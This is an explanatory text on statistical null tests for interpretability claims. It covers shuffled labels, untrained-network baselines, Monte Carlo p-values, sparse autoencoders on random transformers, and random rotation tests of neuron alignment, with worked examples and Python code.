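Shuffling labels one word or one pixel at a time is usually a mistake, because neighbouring words and pixels aren't independent. Suppose we have 100 documents of 1,000 words each, and the concept "legal text" applies to all the words of a document or to none. If a neuron's activation also depends only on the document, there are only 100 independent observations, and a correlation of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. A word-by-word shuffle treats all 100,000 words as independent, so the same correlation appears to be 32 standard errors from zero.

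The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole documents, but this works less well for a concept that varies within a text, such as "past tense". One can instead shift the sequence of labels along the text by a random number of words, wrapping it around at the end, so that runs of past-tense labels stay together.

For images, one can give each photo the complete label mask of another photo. The sky then stays at the top and keeps a plausible shape. A neuron that responds to the top of every image will overlap with the swapped sky masks about as much as with the real ones, so it fails the test, as it should. Swapping masks only among kitchen photos is stricter, because a "stove" neuron that really responds to kitchens in general will overlap with the stove mask from another kitchen nearly as much as with the correct one.

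These shuffles control only for what they preserve. For example, a neuron that responds to bright regions would still match the real sky mask better than a borrowed one, so it would pass the test.

### New weights and old checkpoints

Neuron 17 in a network with new random weights does not correspond to neuron 17 in the trained network. Comparing the two networks therefore requires a summary of the layer, such as the number of unique detectors or the best score that any neuron reaches for "lamp". Comparing a rotated layer with the original also requires such a summary.

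The effects of randomising a single block are hard to isolate. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so information about a concept can bypass the random block. Because the later blocks also receive inputs unlike those in training, the cleanest place to measure is directly after the randomised block.

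Checkpoints let one follow a single neuron as it comes to match a concept, because each neuron keeps the same position in the network throughout training. But checkpoints from one training run depend heavily on one another, so ten of them can't be treated as ten independent samples.

The randomisation must also be able to change the score. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. If the layer's activations are rotated, the probe can learn rotated weights and do exactly as well (under the usual kinds of regularisation). A rotation is therefore useless as a null test for a linear probe, though it is the obvious one for single neurons.

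### The Monte Carlo p-value

Let $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ be the observed result, for instance the number of unique detectors, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the results from $B$ random draws. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

This is the same formula as in the maximum-score permutation test. The added 1 counts the observed result. If the ingredient makes no difference, the observed result is one more draw from the same source, and each of the $B+1$ results is equally likely to be the largest. The observed result is therefore the largest by chance with probability $1/(B+1)$. Without the added 1, the p-value in that case would be zero.

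With 10 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. With 19 it is exactly 0.05, and with 20 it is 1/21, or 0.048, so at least 20 draws are needed to get below 0.05. With 20, a single null result as high as the observed one doubles the p-value to 0.095. With 100, up to four null results can be that high and the p-value stays below 0.05.

*Dead Salmons* stresses that the formula is valid for any number of draws $B$, and that more draws improve only power and resolution. The resolution can still be too coarse when there are several tests. With twelve layers and a Bonferroni correction, the smallest possible corrected value from 100 draws is 12/101, or about 0.12, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 239 draws. Recording the best layer's score in each draw avoids this problem.

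The idea of "one more draw from the same source" is a bit strange for random weights, because nobody thinks a trained network might be a random one. Its weights at least differ in size. A small p-value shows only that the trained network differs from the random ones in some way that affects the score, so it's worth making the random networks as similar to the trained one as possible in every respect that the claim isn't about.

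### Sentiment, grammar and geography

*Dead Salmons* found correlations in a random BERT between sentiment and principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It averaged the activations over all the words in each sentence. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for p < 0.05, and about one in twenty unrelated components will reach it by chance.

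The classifier succeeds on the same random network for a different reason. The network gives every word an arbitrary vector, but a word such as "awful" gets the same vector each time. The average over a sentence therefore contains traces of its words, and a classifier can learn that some of these traces go with bad reviews.

To measure how much of a probe's success comes from this, *Dead Salmons* runs three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks. The first trains probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences, with ten-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none does significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. If the significance cut-off was 0.05, then at each layer at least five of the 100 randomised networks must have done as well as the trained one.

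This is a surprisingly poor result for BERT, and the set-up may be part of the reason. A layer of this version of BERT has 768 neurons and each probe is trained on 900 sentences, so the probe has almost one weight per sentence and can easily fit noise. The gap between BERT and the random networks does grow in the later layers. The result is better read as showing that this experiment doesn't distinguish BERT from the random networks than that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

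The probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, use 500 sentences from a standard collection of news text. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, and is significantly higher than for the random networks only in those layers. The random networks still preserve information about which word was the input, and this is enough to predict its part of speech fairly well because most words are usually the same part of speech.

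The third experiment tests how well probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks here keep the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each piece of text before the first block, and randomise only the blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone explains about 45% of the variance in location ($R^2 \approx 0.45$), roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After all the random blocks, this falls to about 38%. The trained blocks do slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference is about 25 standard deviations.

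Keeping the embeddings was a sensible choice. If they had been randomised too, the null networks would presumably have contained almost no geographic information, and the comparison would have credited the trained blocks with information already in the embeddings. However, the gain of 25 standard deviations could still be modest in absolute terms, because it is measured against the spread among random networks, which can be tiny.

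### Measuring badly and measuring the wrong thing

*Dead Salmons* separates two problems that are easy to confuse in these examples. Estimation error means that a measured value is off because of limited data, an unlucky random seed or a missing correction for multiple comparisons. In an estimand/claim mismatch, the measured value may be perfectly accurate, but it isn't the quantity that the claim is about. (The estimand is whatever a measurement is an estimate of.)

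Imagining unlimited data helps to tell these kinds of chance apart. The weak correlations in the random BERT would mostly shrink towards zero. The classifier would, if anything, become more accurate, because the random network preserves word identity. The mistake would be to conclude from this accuracy that the network computes sentiment. Chance from sampling is an estimation error. Chance from direction is a mismatch, because the neuron's score is right but someone has taken it as evidence of how the neuron compares with other directions.

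Corrections and larger samples deal with estimation error, and null tests of the network or its axes deal with much of the mismatch. Neither solves what *Dead Salmons* regards as the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. In its smallest example, an input is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is on if either node is on. "The output depends on A" and "the output depends on B" both predict the normal behaviour perfectly. Only forcing one node on while the input is off reveals that both matter.

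*Dead Salmons* argues that many of the fixes for interpretability's failures so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are statistical remedies that researchers rediscovered one at a time. This is its reply to the view that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods, rather than more statistics, will fix them. The reply seems right for neuron labelling, where searching over thousands of neuron-concept pairs produces chance matches whichever match score is used.

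Realists, who think a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should find it, most need evidence that singles out one explanation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't always single one out, because two can be equally simple, as A alone and B alone are in the example.

Others would treat explanations as descriptive statistics and leave causality out. *Dead Salmons* accepts this for claims about correlation, which include many neuron labels, but not for claims that a component carries out some step. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it is useful, and the paper replies that a benchmark of usefulness without a null can also mislead. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from the tests. A neuron search is often exploratory, but the tests become necessary when someone reports a label as a finding.

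### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The largest comparison with untrained networks concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions in a layer and describes each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Each direction, called a latent, has its own activation, and researchers label latents much as they label neurons.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

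- the trained model;
- a model with all weights random, but with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token (a word or piece of a word) gets a fresh random vector.

For 100 latents per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation from examples on which the latent was active. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the latent was active. The score is an AUC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

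In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The smaller models showed a broadly similar pattern, though the random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on ten times as much data for two of the models, and the pattern didn't change.

The control supports the word-identity explanation. It keeps all the trained weights but gives a word such as "awful" a different vector each time it appears, and the scores fall sharply. Two of its first-layer latents scored 0.503 and 0.497. A network with random weights and consistent embeddings scores far higher.

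Looking at individual latents makes this easier to believe. One latent from a fully random network is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Mississippi, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. It clearly responds to the token rather than a meaning, but the language model's explanation describes it as representing individuals or entities with authority over something.

An incorrect explanation can also score highly. A latent in the first layer of the trained model is active on "Kre", as in Kreiger and Kreber, but its explanation describes words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or return. The explanation scores 0.961.

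Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. A latent with low entropy responds to one token or a few. Entropy rises with depth in the trained model and stays low in the random ones. For the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, they give details of sixteen randomly sampled latents, two from every fourth layer. The average entropy is 0.14 in the earlier half of these layers and 0.52 in the later half, while the average score falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

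Deeper latents score lower on the usual measure, probably in part because they respond to something harder to describe than a single token. The trained model does have latents with both high entropy and a high score. One in layer 16, for example, has an entropy of 0.414 and scores 0.957; its label is about numbers used as identifiers, and its examples are mostly European street addresses. In random models, the score tends to fall as entropy rises. Averaging over all latents hides this difference, so it would be fairer to compare trained and random latents of similar entropy.

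An average interpretability score therefore shows that explanations predict activations, but not that a network learned the concepts the explanations describe. It also isn't a good guide to the quality of the autoencoder. Very small autoencoders reconstructed the activations of a one-billion-parameter model much less accurately than the standard ones did, but their latents got similar interpretability scores.

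Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their comparison isn't a Monte Carlo test, which would need many random draws. Each version of the largest model took about 70 hours on one GPU, so 20 draws would take 1,400 hours. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds only for the smallest model. A Monte Carlo test on single neurons would take far less computing time because there is no autoencoder to train.

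### Randomising the dictionary

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and randomise the tool used to interpret it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' directions at or near their random starting values. These baselines scored close to normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits of the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

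The "soft-frozen" baseline is only partly random. Each output direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $u$. For any direction $t$ at right angles to $u$, the mixture $0.8u + 0.6t$ satisfies this constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore learn a great deal, so its good results are weaker evidence against the value of learned directions than those of the baselines with fully fixed weights.

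Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger case with artificial data, whose true directions they know. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 directions, even though they explained 71% of the variance.

### Is a match in an untrained network false?

There is a good argument that it often isn't. Suppose an input consists of a few active features out of many, such as the words in a sentence. Write the features as a vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and the activations as $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

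$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The features are the same as before and just as sparse, but they now lie along new directions, the columns of $WD$. An autoencoder that finds them in a random network has made no error. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves and accept that autoencoders may be faithfully describing the simple computation of a random network.

Heap and colleagues also tested small random networks with a nonlinear step. The outputs looked almost as sparse for structureless Gaussian inputs as for inputs built from sparse features, so a random network may create some apparent structure of its own. They leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

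The "Stark" latent would presumably respond to "Stark" in new text as well. The statement "this latent responds to the token Stark" is true, so a null test that counted it as a false positive would be testing something other than whether the statement is true. *Dead Salmons* makes the same point about parts of speech, since the layers that do no better than the random networks still contain the information. The comparison with random networks measures how much training adds.

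The size of that increment depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their explanation is that a rare word is already a sparse feature of a text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare or visible in any single part of the input. *Dead Salmons* likewise suggests testing a property that a linear probe can't detect from the tokens. An untrained network is a demanding baseline when the input already reveals the concept, but a weak one when the concept takes several steps to compute.

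An untrained network is also the wrong baseline for claims about single neurons. In an invented example, the best neuron for "lamp" has an IoU of 0.20, the best neuron in comparable untrained networks reaches 0.06, and the best of an equal number of random directions in the trained layer reaches 0.19. The layer has clearly learned something about lamps, but almost any set of that many directions in it would have included one that matches "lamp" about as well as the best neuron does.

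### From the claim to the null

A useful rule is to write the claim as a contrast, "the match is due to X and not merely to Y", and then randomise X while keeping Y intact. To test "the neuron responds to the stove and not merely the kitchen", the control swaps stove masks among kitchens. To test "the blocks compute where a city is, beyond what can be inferred from its name", the control combines random blocks with trained embeddings. If the claim is that training produced the match, the null needs new weights of the same scale as the trained ones. A claim that doesn't mention training doesn't need an untrained network.

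The claim "this is the lamp neuron" needs two nulls. The first shuffles the labels between whole images, to test whether the match could be an accident of the probe dataset. The second tests whether the match belongs to the neuron and not merely to the layer. It applies a random rotation to the layer's activations, which preserves all the layer's information about lamps and replaces only the axes.

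## Running a random rotation test

Bau and colleagues ran their rotation test to check an earlier claim about single neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had compared units in the higher layers of image networks with random combinations of the same units and reported finding no difference in how meaningful the two were.

### Random directions judged by eye

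One way to guess what a unit responds to is to look at the images that activate it most. If $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$, the top image for unit $i$ in a collection $I$ is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in I}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the product is simply the unit's activation. Szegedy and colleagues also did this with a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$. They used images that the networks had not seen in training, first with a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and then with AlexNet. The top images for a random direction seemed to have something in common, just as those for a single unit did.

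Szegedy and colleagues' result is decent evidence that a random direction can look meaningful, but weak evidence that random directions look meaningful as often as units do, because they judged the images by eye and gave no score or count. People can find a common theme in many small sets of pictures.

To test Bau and colleagues' two hypotheses, we can use a match score to count matches before and after rotating the axes. If most directions match some concept, the number of matches should stay about the same, though the concepts may differ. If training has aligned concepts with individual neurons, the number should fall.

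### The procedure

For the 256 neurons of AlexNet's conv5, the test goes as follows.

1. Run the probe dataset through the network and store the activation vector at every position of every image.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ with 256 rows and 256 columns.
3. Multiply all the activation vectors by this same $Q$. Each row of $Q$ contains the weights of one new axis.
4. Find a new level $T_k$ for each new axis, so that again only 0.5% of positions exceed it.
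5. Repeat the whole concept search on the new axes and count the unique detectors.
6. Return to step 2 until there are at least 20 such counts, and compare them with the count for the original neurons, using the Monte Carlo p-value.

An orthogonal matrix has rows of length 1 that are all at right angles to one another. It should also come from a uniform distribution, so that no orientation of the axes is more likely than any other. A few lines of Python are enough:

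```python
A = rng.standard_normal((n, n))
Q, R = np.linalg.qr(A)
Q = Q * np.sign(np.diag(R))
if np.linalg.det(Q) < 0:
    Q[0] = -Q[0]
rotated = activations @ Q.T    # one row per position
```

The first line fills a matrix $A$ with independent draws from a normal distribution. The second factors it as $A = QR$, where $Q$ is orthogonal and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal. One way to do this by hand is the Gram-Schmidt method, which goes through the columns of $A$ in order, subtracts from each the parts that lie along the columns already processed, and scales the remainder to length 1.

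The third line is easy to forget. Flipping the sign of a column of $Q$ and of the matching row of $R$ leaves their product unchanged, so there are many valid factorisations, and which one the software returns depends on numerical considerations. For instance, NumPy's usual routine always makes the top left entry of $Q$ negative, so neuron 1 always has a negative weight on the first new axis. Making the diagonal of $R$ positive leaves only one solution.

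The uniformity is easy to prove when the factorisation is unique. Let $U$ be any fixed orthogonal matrix. $UA$ has the same distribution as $A$, because the joint distribution of independent standard normal variables is the same in every direction. The factorisation of $UA$ is $(UQ)R$, so $UQ$ has the same distribution as $Q$, and no orientation is more likely than another.

The determinant check turns a reflection into a rotation. It makes little difference here, since a random direction and its opposite are equally likely. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with *Network Dissection* includes both the sign correction and the determinant check.

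The counting rule has to be the same for both sets of axes. The published method keeps only the top label for each neuron, but a plotting script in the released code takes the best concept in each category, so one neuron can count for both "sky" and "blue". The script's total of unique detectors also adds up neurons rather than distinct concepts, which looks like a mistake. It is unclear whether any published figure depends on this total, but anyone reusing the script should check it.

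### Why the rotated layer keeps the same information

Multiplying by the transpose $Q^\top$ undoes the rotation, since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. If $f(x)$ is the original layer and $r = Qf(x)$ the rotated one, then $f(x) = Q^\top r$. The distance between any two activation vectors also stays the same. Writing the rest of the network as $g$, so that its output is $g(f(x))$, Bau and colleagues define

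$$g'(r) = g(Q^\top r)$$

This second network takes the rotated layer as its input and produces exactly the same outputs, so a fall in the number of detectors can't come from a loss of information about the concepts.

In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and froze it up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5. They then reinitialised and retrained the three layers above, once with the pool5 activations rotated and once without. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

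We should expect a near tie, because the first retrained layer can learn rotated weights, just as a linear probe can. If its initial weights are independent normal draws with equal variance, as is usual for AlexNet, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so plain gradient descent behaves the same way with or without the rotation. The difference of 0.2 points is presumably variation between training runs.

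### Partial rotations

A full random rotation replaces every neuron with a mixture of all 256. Bau and colleagues also tested partial rotations, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the neurons unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is the full rotation.

Any rotation $Q$ of a 256-dimensional space consists of 128 separate rotations, each in its own plane and with its own angle. Schur decomposition finds these planes and angles. Multiplying every angle by $\alpha$ and rebuilding the matrix gives $Q^\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ a plane that $Q$ turns by 90 degrees turns by 45.

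For a uniform random rotation in a space this large, the angles are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. The average cosine similarity between a new axis and the neuron it started from is then the average of $\cos(\alpha\theta)$ over those angles, which is $\sin(\pi\alpha)/(\pi\alpha)$:

| $\alpha$ | Average similarity to the original neuron |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 |
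| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.00 |

The early steps therefore change the similarity only slightly, and more than half of the total change happens between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. A plot of the number of detectors against $\alpha$ is best read with this uneven change in mind.

Partial rotations also help test the code. At $\alpha = 0$ the count must equal the original exactly, and it should change gradually as $\alpha$ increases. But all the points on one curve come from the same $Q$, so five steps of smooth decline are not independent confirmations.

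### What happened to AlexNet

The first result, in 2017, came from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier collection of scene photographs. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the number fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased. Bau and colleagues concluded that the results fit the second hypothesis but not the first.

Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNet networks, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks. It fell further in the Places365 network, which they explain by that network having more detectors to begin with.

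Ten rotations can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, however large the drop is, and a single rotation can't give one below 1/2. If each of the two networks scored higher than all ten of its rotations, and the rotations were independent, the probability of both results happening by chance would be 1/121, or about 0.008. However, this combined test only addresses whether at least one of the networks has aligned axes.

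This limit is not a good reason to doubt the drop in AlexNet. Every rotation samples 256 directions, so the count should vary fairly little from one rotation to the next, and an 80% difference is very large. Still, computing a proper p-value would not have taken long. The instructions for the released code give about 40 minutes for a full search of conv5, so ten more rotations would have taken less than seven hours per network.

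Zhou and colleagues also compared the best single neuron for each of five concepts with the best axis of a rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the neuron had a higher IoU and more convincing top images. For "head", the rotated axis's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the neuron's.

That example suggests how Szegedy and colleagues could have seen no difference. If one neuron in a mixture occasionally has very high activations, it can supply nearly all of the mixture's top images. Those images will then share a theme even if the mixture's other neurons have little to do with it.

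### How the threshold changes the verdict

The number of unique detectors depends on an IoU cut-off of 0.04, and the choice of cut-off can matter more than one might expect. A toy case lets us calculate its effect exactly.

Take $k$ neurons that are perfect detectors. Each is active on its own 5% of inputs, which are exactly the inputs that contain its concept, and no two of these concepts ever occur together. Add up the neurons with equal weights and use the top 5% of inputs as the mask of the sum. If the neurons are equally strong, each supplies $1/k$ of this mask. The overlap with any one concept is then 5%/$k$ of all inputs, and the union is 5% + 5% − 5%/$k$, so

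$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1/k}{2 - 1/k} = \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The IoU is 1/3 for a sum of two neurons and falls to 0.04 only when the number of neurons, $k$, reaches 13. A sum of twelve neurons has an IoU of 0.043 with each of the twelve concepts and still counts as a detector, although only about 8% of its mask falls on the concept in its label.

| Detection threshold | Largest number of neurons in a sum that still passes |
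|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Twelve neurons have a complete set of orthogonal axes whose weights are all the same size (a scaled Hadamard matrix). One axis adds all twelve neurons, and each of the other eleven adds six and subtracts the other six. On these eleven axes, an input where a subtracted neuron is active has a negative value, so the top 5% of inputs are divided among only the six concepts of the added neurons, and the IoU with each is 1/11, or 0.09.

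This layer has twelve unique detectors before the rotation. With a threshold of 0.04, all twelve new axes are also detectors. They could have twelve different labels, depending on how ties between concepts are broken, and the test would then show no drop. With a threshold of 0.1, the number of unique detectors falls from twelve to zero.

Weak detectors make the test result look much better. If each neuron has an IoU of only 0.1 with its concept, because about 18% of its mask falls on the concept and the rest on inputs with none of the twelve, all twelve neurons pass the 0.04 threshold. After the same rotation, the IoU is at most about 0.015, so no axis passes. The drop is 100%, whereas the layer of perfect detectors could show no drop at the same threshold.

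The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how far the original scores are above the cut-off. Real scores tend to be low; the best single-concept labels in Mu and Andreas's scene classifier had a mean IoU of 0.059. If many neurons in AlexNet were only just above 0.04, a moderate fall in scores could have produced the 80% drop, so it doesn't mean that concepts match the rotated axes 80% less well.

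One remedy is to report the counts at several thresholds. Another is to drop the threshold, take the best score that any axis reaches for each concept, and average these scores over concepts. In the toy layer, this average falls clearly under rotation in both cases, from 1 to 0.09 for the perfect detectors and from 0.1 to about 0.015 for the weak ones. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, use a score of this kind for language models. They choose the axis with the strongest correlation on one part of the data and measure its correlation on another. They average over ten rotations, each at ten nonzero values of $\alpha$.

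The best score has a blind spot of its own, which two of the perfect neurons are enough to show. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the axes

$$\frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The sum has an IoU of 1/3 with each concept, as before. The difference is positive only where neuron 1 is active, so its top 5% of inputs are exactly the inputs with concept 1, and its IoU with concept 1 is 1. By this measure it is a perfect detector, even though it weights neuron 2 as heavily as neuron 1.

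This happens because the mask leaves out everything below its threshold, including the inputs on which neuron 2 makes the difference strongly negative. Correlation includes these inputs. If every activation is either 0 or 1, the correlation with concept 1 is 1 for neuron 1 and about 0.73 for the difference. A rotation test using correlation would therefore score the neuron higher, while one using IoU would score the two equally.

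### Testing one neuron at a time

Even in the rotated AlexNet, a fifth as many concepts had a detector as in the original. A drop for the layer as a whole therefore leaves open whether any particular neuron is better than an arbitrary direction. The test for one neuron is a small variation on the same procedure:

1. Find the neuron's best score over all concepts, $s_i$.
2. Draw $B$ random directions. A vector of independent normal numbers, divided by its length, is a uniform random direction.
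3. For each direction, compute its activations, set its own threshold and find its best score over all concepts.
4. Calculate the neuron's Monte Carlo p-value from the number of directions that score at least $s_i$.
5. Do this for every neuron and correct the p-values for the number of neurons.

Each random direction must be scored on the same set of concepts as the neuron. If a researcher labels a neuron "lamp" because "lamp" scored best out of 1,197 concepts, and then compares it with random directions on "lamp" alone, the comparison is biased in the neuron's favour. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the label using half of the images and compare scores for that one concept on the other half. This tests the label itself, whereas comparing the best scores over all concepts tests whether the neuron is unusually easy to label.

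All 256 neurons can share one set of random directions, but the set has to be large. With a Bonferroni correction, the smallest possible corrected p-value is $256/(B+1)$, so getting below 0.05 takes at least 5,120 directions. As it happens, 20 full rotations contain exactly that many, since each row of a uniform random rotation is itself a uniform random direction. The same 20 searches can thus serve for both the layer and its individual neurons. (Rows of the same rotation are at right angles and so not quite independent, but independent random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly at right angles too.)

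For example, suppose a neuron's best IoU is 0.11 and three of the 5,120 directions score at least as high. Its p-value is 4/5,121, or about 0.0008. With the Bonferroni correction this becomes 0.2, which isn't significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would accept the neuron at a false discovery rate of 0.05 if at least three other neurons had p-values as low as this one or lower.

This test can miss good neurons when some concepts are easier to match by chance than others. If random directions often reach an IoU of 0.15 for "sky" but never exceed 0.03 for "lamp", a lamp neuron with an IoU of 0.10 will fail, because the test compares it with the random directions' best scores for any concept. Applying the min-P method to both the neuron and the random directions solves this problem, as it does in the permutation test.

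### Common errors

Keeping the original neurons' thresholds after a rotation can invalidate the test, because an activation that is rare for a single neuron can be practically impossible for a mixture. If a neuron is usually silent and sometimes very active, its top 0.5% of activations might lie more than five standard deviations above the mean. A mixture of many such neurons has a distribution much closer to the normal curve, where only about one value in 3.5 million is that high. With 60,000 images and the 13 × 13 positions of conv5, the mask would shrink from about 51,000 positions to three. Almost every detector would disappear, whatever the neurons represented. Checking that the mask of every new axis covers 0.5% of positions would reveal the error. Bau and colleagues' code avoids it by computing the thresholds from the rotated activations.

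**Unequal scales.** If one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and a second, uncorrelated neuron has a standard deviation of 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two axes that both have a correlation of about 0.995 with the first neuron. Both axes get the first neuron's label, and neither gets the second's. A typical sign of this problem is that many rotated axes share the same few labels, so the number of unique detectors falls much more than the total.

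Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before rotating solves this problem. It leaves the original count unchanged, since the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations are the same at any scale. Bau and colleagues' code rotates the activations without rescaling them, so unequal scales may account for some of the 80% drop.

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) study CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. They warn that activations can appear sensitive to rotation even without meaningful structure if they vary more in some directions than in others. Rescaling individual neurons doesn't remove all such differences, because correlated neurons still produce directions with large variance. Zhao and colleagues therefore test singular vectors, which have the same variance in every direction.

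A few extreme inputs can have a similar effect. In most of their models, de Varda and colleagues found that the first token of a sentence, and often a final punctuation mark or special token, had activations orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens. This inflated their results, so they excluded those tokens. If removing a handful of inputs substantially changes the gap between the original and rotated axes, the gap depends on those inputs and is little evidence about the rest.

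**Mixing up activations before and after the nonlinearity.** AlexNet's nonlinearity, ReLU, is applied to each neuron separately and replaces negative activations with zero. It therefore treats the neurons' axes differently from all others. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) reports that activation functions directly produce special axes of this kind.

Rotating the activations either before or after ReLU is valid, as long as the comparison is with the unrotated activations from the same point. Applying ReLU to the rotated activations is a mistake, because it discards the negative values on the new axes and $Q^\top$ can no longer recover the original activations. The rotated axes then have no negative values, whereas those of a correctly rotated layer have many.

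Whether the rotation is applied before or after ReLU can still change the rotated count, though it hardly affects the original count. ReLU doesn't change a neuron's highest activations, so the neuron's mask is almost the same before and after it, provided that the neuron is active at more than 0.5% of positions. A mixture also depends on its neurons' negative values, which ReLU sets to zero, so its mask can be quite different. The standard AlexNet for Caffe, the software that Bau and colleagues used, overwrites the conv5 activations with the output of ReLU, so they presumably rotated the activations after it. It would be sensible to run the test at both points and report both results.

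Zhao and colleagues deliberately give each embedding its own random rotation, keeping only its length, to test whether the embeddings have any preferred directions. For pure noise images, their two tests gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.81, so neither found significant evidence of preferred directions, as expected.

In a test of neurons, applying a different rotation to each input's activations would destroy all the information about concepts, so the detectors would disappear from any layer, whether or not its concepts align with neurons. A linear probe reveals the mistake, because its accuracy drops to chance after separate rotations but stays the same after a single shared rotation.

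A p-value stuck at its minimum is a sign that the test used too few rotations. Instead of a p-value, some researchers use the size of the gap between the original value and the rotated ones. In one of their analyses, de Varda and colleagues count the original axes as different if their value is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of ten rotations. This assumes that the rotated values follow a normal distribution. Ten values also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the true rate of false positives is nearly 5% rather than the 2.5% implied by the cut-off.

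Testing more networks also avoids the limit that the number of rotations places on the p-value. In their main analyses, de Varda and colleagues average over the rotations and treat each of twelve models as one observation, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1/2,048, however few rotations they use per model. But this supports a claim about models of that kind in general, and testing one layer of one network still requires at least 20 rotations of that layer.

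## Rotation tests on language models and other networks

A network's axes can matter only if something in the network or its training treats them differently from other directions. In AlexNet, ReLU does this. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and −1, which ReLU changes to 3 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become 1.41 and 2.83. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. Rotating such a layer before ReLU therefore changes what the network computes.

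Without such a function between two layers, nothing in the computation fixes the axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the simplest case, a network whose output is $W_2W_1x$. For any rotation $O$,

$$W_2W_1x = (W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x$$

Training could equally have produced the weights on the right, and the first layer's neurons would then be mixtures of the original ones. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network or its training singles out.

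A transformer has layers of both kinds. Each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

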